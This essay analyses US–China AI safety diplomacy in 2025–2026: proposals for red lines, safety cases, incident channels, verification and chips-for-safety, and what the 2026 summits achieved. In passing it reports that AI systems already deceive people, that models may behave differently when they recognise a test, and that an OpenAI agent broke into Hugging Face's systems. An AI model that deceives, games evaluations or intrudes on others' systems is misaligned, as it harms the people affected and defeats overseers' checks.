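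Regulators would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A biology threshold, for example, might be the ability to solve laboratory problems as well as a trained virologist. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and a government could forbid further training or release until experts had approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions it was designed for.

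Each government would have to regulate its own companies and accept slower releases. In return it would get safer AI at home and, if the other government did the same, some protection from foreign accidents. The scientists also want an international body to make sure countries adopt minimum safety measures. Countries could eventually make access to their markets depend on compliance, which is far more than Singer or Sheehan asks for.

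The biggest difficulty is that, as the Venice statement acknowledges, the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. It is therefore hard to see how a developer could prove that a general-purpose model will never deceive anyone. Strict regulators might have to block every model above the threshold, while lenient ones might accept safety cases that prove very little.

The scientists may already have had some influence. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin says that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the group's statements when making policy. But Zhang helps convene the meetings and gives no examples.

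In July 2025 Hinton, Yao and other scientists met again at IDAIS in Shanghai and discussed evidence that AI systems were already deceiving people. The Shanghai statement repeats the demand for safety assurances from developers. It also calls for verifiable red lines and an international body to develop standards and ways to check compliance. The scientists also called for research into systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Deception is a serious problem for the Venice plan because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass all of them.

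Who would write the rules is also in dispute. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua CISS accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. But Dong argues that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look legitimate. Chinese regulators could hardly accept safety cases on those terms, so Dong wants the two countries to design the checks together.

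Other experts want red lines for the two governments' own forces. AsiaOne reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because each country could otherwise use the phrase to mean a different degree of autonomy.

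### Limits on the pace of AI

The most demanding proposals would slow AI development. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asked the two governments to start discussing a slowdown (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*). It argued that researchers need time to learn how to control advanced models, and that competition between companies and countries deprives them of it.

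Under the proposal, the two governments would first define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing AI development. They might agree, for instance, that an AI system able to improve itself without human help qualifies. A working group of officials, scientists and companies would then discuss how to respond. The proposal doesn't include a pause or a speed limit. The think tank also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and control. It thinks the United States could benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers might build the methods into their open models. Publishing would carry a risk of leaking capability, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful.

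A real limit would require both countries to give up some of the speed they are competing for. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause that month "because the Chinese won't pause". Many in China are just as suspicious. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who see American calls to slow down as a way to contain China. Kimmel expects the same reaction to Plan A, a proposal under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

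Any limit would also need verification. Kimmel cites the two governments' 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through hacking with the intent of helping their own companies. The promise soon failed, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

The Venice scientists suggest several ways to check compliance, including independent audits, software records, mechanisms built into AI chips, and declarations of large training runs. Dong adds that modern cryptography can let an inspector confirm, for example, that the model a company released is the same one that passed a safety test, without revealing the model's weights. But Dong warns that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so inspectors would have to keep checking. Cryptography also can't reveal a second model that a company trains in secret. To find one, inspectors would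 need to know where the large computers are and what they are being used for.

These difficulties partly explain why the advocates differ so much in ambition. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo, who wants the two governments to define red lines on subjects such as biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both want too much at this stage, and would consider red lines only after the two sides had built up some trust. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus, whereas the Venice scientists ultimately want an international system that prevents anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. The advocates disagree largely about timing. Sheehan concedes that, depending on how the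 technology develops, his approach may not be enough, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

### Chips for safety

China may ask for something in return for accepting limits, most obviously an easing of US export controls on advanced chips. Such a bargain, known as chips for safety, has some logic, because chips might make a deal more attractive to China if Salib is right that it won't agree to stay in second place.

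Singer and Sheehan both reject the idea. Sheehan argues that AI safety is a changing problem and only people who genuinely want to solve it will keep working on it, so a half-hearted concession to another country would achieve little. If Chinese officials want only chips, he would walk away. Singer thinks a grand bargain to ease the whole AI rivalry is neither realistic nor desirable.

Sheehan's argument is convincing for research and testing, where a reluctant partner could easily do the minimum. It is weaker for commitments that outsiders can observe, such as declaring a large data centre, because China's motives would matter less. Even so, the United States would be taking the greater risk, because it couldn't take back chips it had delivered, while China could abandon its commitments at any time.

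MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should neither trade chips for safety nor use safety talks to limit Chinese models. McGuire wants tighter export controls and thinks they are compatible with cooperation on safety.

China could also demand concessions simply for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for China to want an incident channel for its own reasons, and they see signs that it might. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

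Chinese scholars stress equal treatment more than chips. Concordia AI reports that Cai Cuihong wants both countries to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming experience on a reciprocal basis. Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. This is much less than easing export controls, though it would still let the schedule of talks influence them.

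China's state broadcaster, CCTV, was blunter. In August 2026 it argued that the United States must first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies, and it suggested independent audits. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already mostly met this demand. An Illinois law, for example, will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But in September 2026 the federal government was still keeping its framework for reviewing models secret, so Chinese officials could not check how strictly it treated American companies.

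## What the two governments took up in 2026

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Bessent, who led the AI talks for the United States, also described an understanding on military AI and plans to exchange testing methods. By early December there was no public sign that any of this was in operation. The announcements did not mention biological misuse by name.

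### Beijing, May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between the governments, but did not list any subjects for it.

Bessent was more specific, saying the two delegations would agree on best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This aim overlaps with what the advocates want because it covers terrorists looking for a pathogen. But it also covers criminals looking for passwords, and it leaves out loss of control, which can happen without a bad actor. Taken literally, it would also mean restricting open-weight models, including those of the leading Chinese developers.

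The Chinese position was broader and vaguer. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could mean testing models before release or many other things. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, though China had not officially confirmed that timetable when Concordia AI reported it. The talks started after 18 weeks.

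### New York and Washington, September

Shortly before the talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The same week, China's Foreign Ministry criticised American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

The talks opened on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks had excluded chip export controls, the subject China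 has most consistently wanted to reopen.

Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal. Li called the talks "not bad", and the state news agency Xinhua mentioned AI without giving details. On 24 September the commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Geneva talks, some Americans had complained that China sent too many diplomats. This time trade and finance officials led both delegations. They meet often and have other agreements to protect, which might help, but none of the four specialises in testing AI models.

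Trump received Xi at the White House that same day. That morning he had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, which was at best an incomplete summary of the Chinese position. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that, by China's account of the meeting, Xi also proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

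On 26 September both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government promised it "in November". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

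Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Separately, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it might help if one side mistook an AI malfunction for an attack.

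American officials soon played down the agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Bessent was still preparing for the next round of talks.

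### Plans for the November round

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, published the most detailed Chinese description of what that round might cover, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI talks will discuss"). People involved on the Chinese side told it that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

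Yuyuan Tantian suggested starting with a shared scale of AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The two sides would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. These rules would be stricter than the voluntary channel the American researchers designed. Finally, Yuyuan Tantian suggested giving other countries a say. Its proposal explicitly covers loss of control, but it is state-media commentary, not an official Chinese position.

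Bessent gave the American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The testing would take place before release, and the two sides would compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him. This is close to what Singer and Sheehan had asked for. Bessent did not name the tests or the models, and he was describing what he expected, not something China had signed.

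A week later, the incident channel was still mostly a proposal. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly, but nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid such steps just before a round of talks. The presidents met anyway, so the AI talks can apparently survive some pressure over chips.

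Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). BigGo Finance, a market news site, does not explain what the guardrails are, and the phrase is weak evidence that the presidents agreed on actual rules. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

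There is better evidence for an understanding on military AI. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, since a drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Bessent also didn't define involvement, so an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute without checking them could count as involved.

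The understanding extends the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons. But more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Jiang's request for a shared definition of human control remains unmet.

It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published on 24 November 2026, carried a caption that still listed the round as planned for that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

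Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, but does not mention AI. The G20 is unlikely to produce AI rules, because the United States has asked it not to govern AI. By July, the US had also cut back the summit's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet, according to Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

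### The agenda item by item

| Subject | What officials said in 2026 | How far it got | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | No new commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, though Bessent's military understanding would presumably cover them | The 2024 principle, unchanged | Which AI systems may inform a launch decision |
| Other military use | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions | Discussed, and announced by the US | "Involved" and "major" |
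| Loss of control | Xi: AI must stay under human control | Discussed in general terms | Whether an escaped model counts as an incident |
| Biological misuse | Bessent's aim for non-state actors could include it | No public sign of discussion | Everything |
| Model testing | Bessent: the two sides expect to exchange best practices | Announced by the US as a plan | Which tests, which models and who takes part |
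| Incident alerts | Both governments: there will be a channel | Announced by both, with no sign that it is running | What triggers an alert, who answers and what follows |

The advocates made the most progress on incident alerts, the only item in the table that both governments announced in matching words. Model testing came second, but only on the American side. They made the least progress on biological misuse, although it ranked among the top subjects in Kimmel's poll. Officials may have discussed it privately, perhaps as part of Bessent's concern about non-state actors.

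In May the presidents also agreed in principle on a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, and the White House said the board had begun work by the end of September. By then, the same officials had only just agreed to set up an AI channel. A tariff board is easier to organise because governments already know what a tariff is and who collects it. Still, slow diplomacy between the two countries doesn't fully explain the delay on AI.

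### Reactions

Some analysts thought the September agreements were a good start. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the notification mechanism set a precedent for other countries (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China had not yet accepted the mechanism when he spoke, but did so within the week. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the two countries more durable. His claim was about the relationship as a whole, and regular contacts could calm the two governments without making any AI model safer.

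Others had asked for much more. On 23 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China began with the alerts instead. This order is defensible, since a voluntary warning requires less trust than a verified ban, but a warning comes only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's exchange of testing methods could lead there, but it wouldn't impose any obligations on companies.

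Sceptics worry that China will gain from the talks. Trump has said that slowing AI development would help China catch up, and Bessent suggested in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. China has made few tangible gains so far, since the US did not slow down and access to chips tightened. But it may have gained some standing. Roytburg thinks Xi's language at the White House let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. In July China had also launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

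The record supports the concern that nothing will follow more than it supports Dodge and Hochberg's fear that China would sign an agreement and cheat. The two governments have promised so little that this fear hardly applies yet, except to the military understanding, which neither side has announced a way to check.

### Did the advocates cause any of this?

The governments' plans look a lot like the advocates' proposals. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao published a short list that included technical exchanges on safety testing and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Bessent proposed the incident channel in September and described the testing exchange in November. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called in January for official talks to resume. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that experts from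 both countries were also meeting through an informal network of think tanks and universities just before the September summit.

However, a similarity between proposals doesn't prove that one influenced the other. Roytburg compares Bessent's alert plan with the one Amodei took to the Security Council, but Amodei's speech can't have been the source because Bessent had made his proposal three days earlier. AI executives had already been calling for coordination with China, and Bessent knew some of them. In the spring he had helped to repair Anthropic's relations with the administration. He could have got the idea from the companies, the think tanks or his own staff.

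New models probably did more to bring the governments into talks. CICIR, the Beijing think tank, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in an essay on 13 May as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. Bessent was also concerned that week about the most powerful models. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. By September, Bessent's main proposal had changed from keeping models from non-state actors to having the two governments warn each other of incidents. That timing suggests events shaped the agenda, although no official has been quoted making the connection.

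The diplomatic calendar also mattered, because the two presidents planned to meet four times in eight months and needed something to announce. A dialogue is easy to arrange. The advocates probably helped by having workable proposals ready when officials looked for them. The governments then picked the proposals that demanded the least of them. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods require no change from AI companies, whereas a serious effort against biological misuse would have to address open-weight models.
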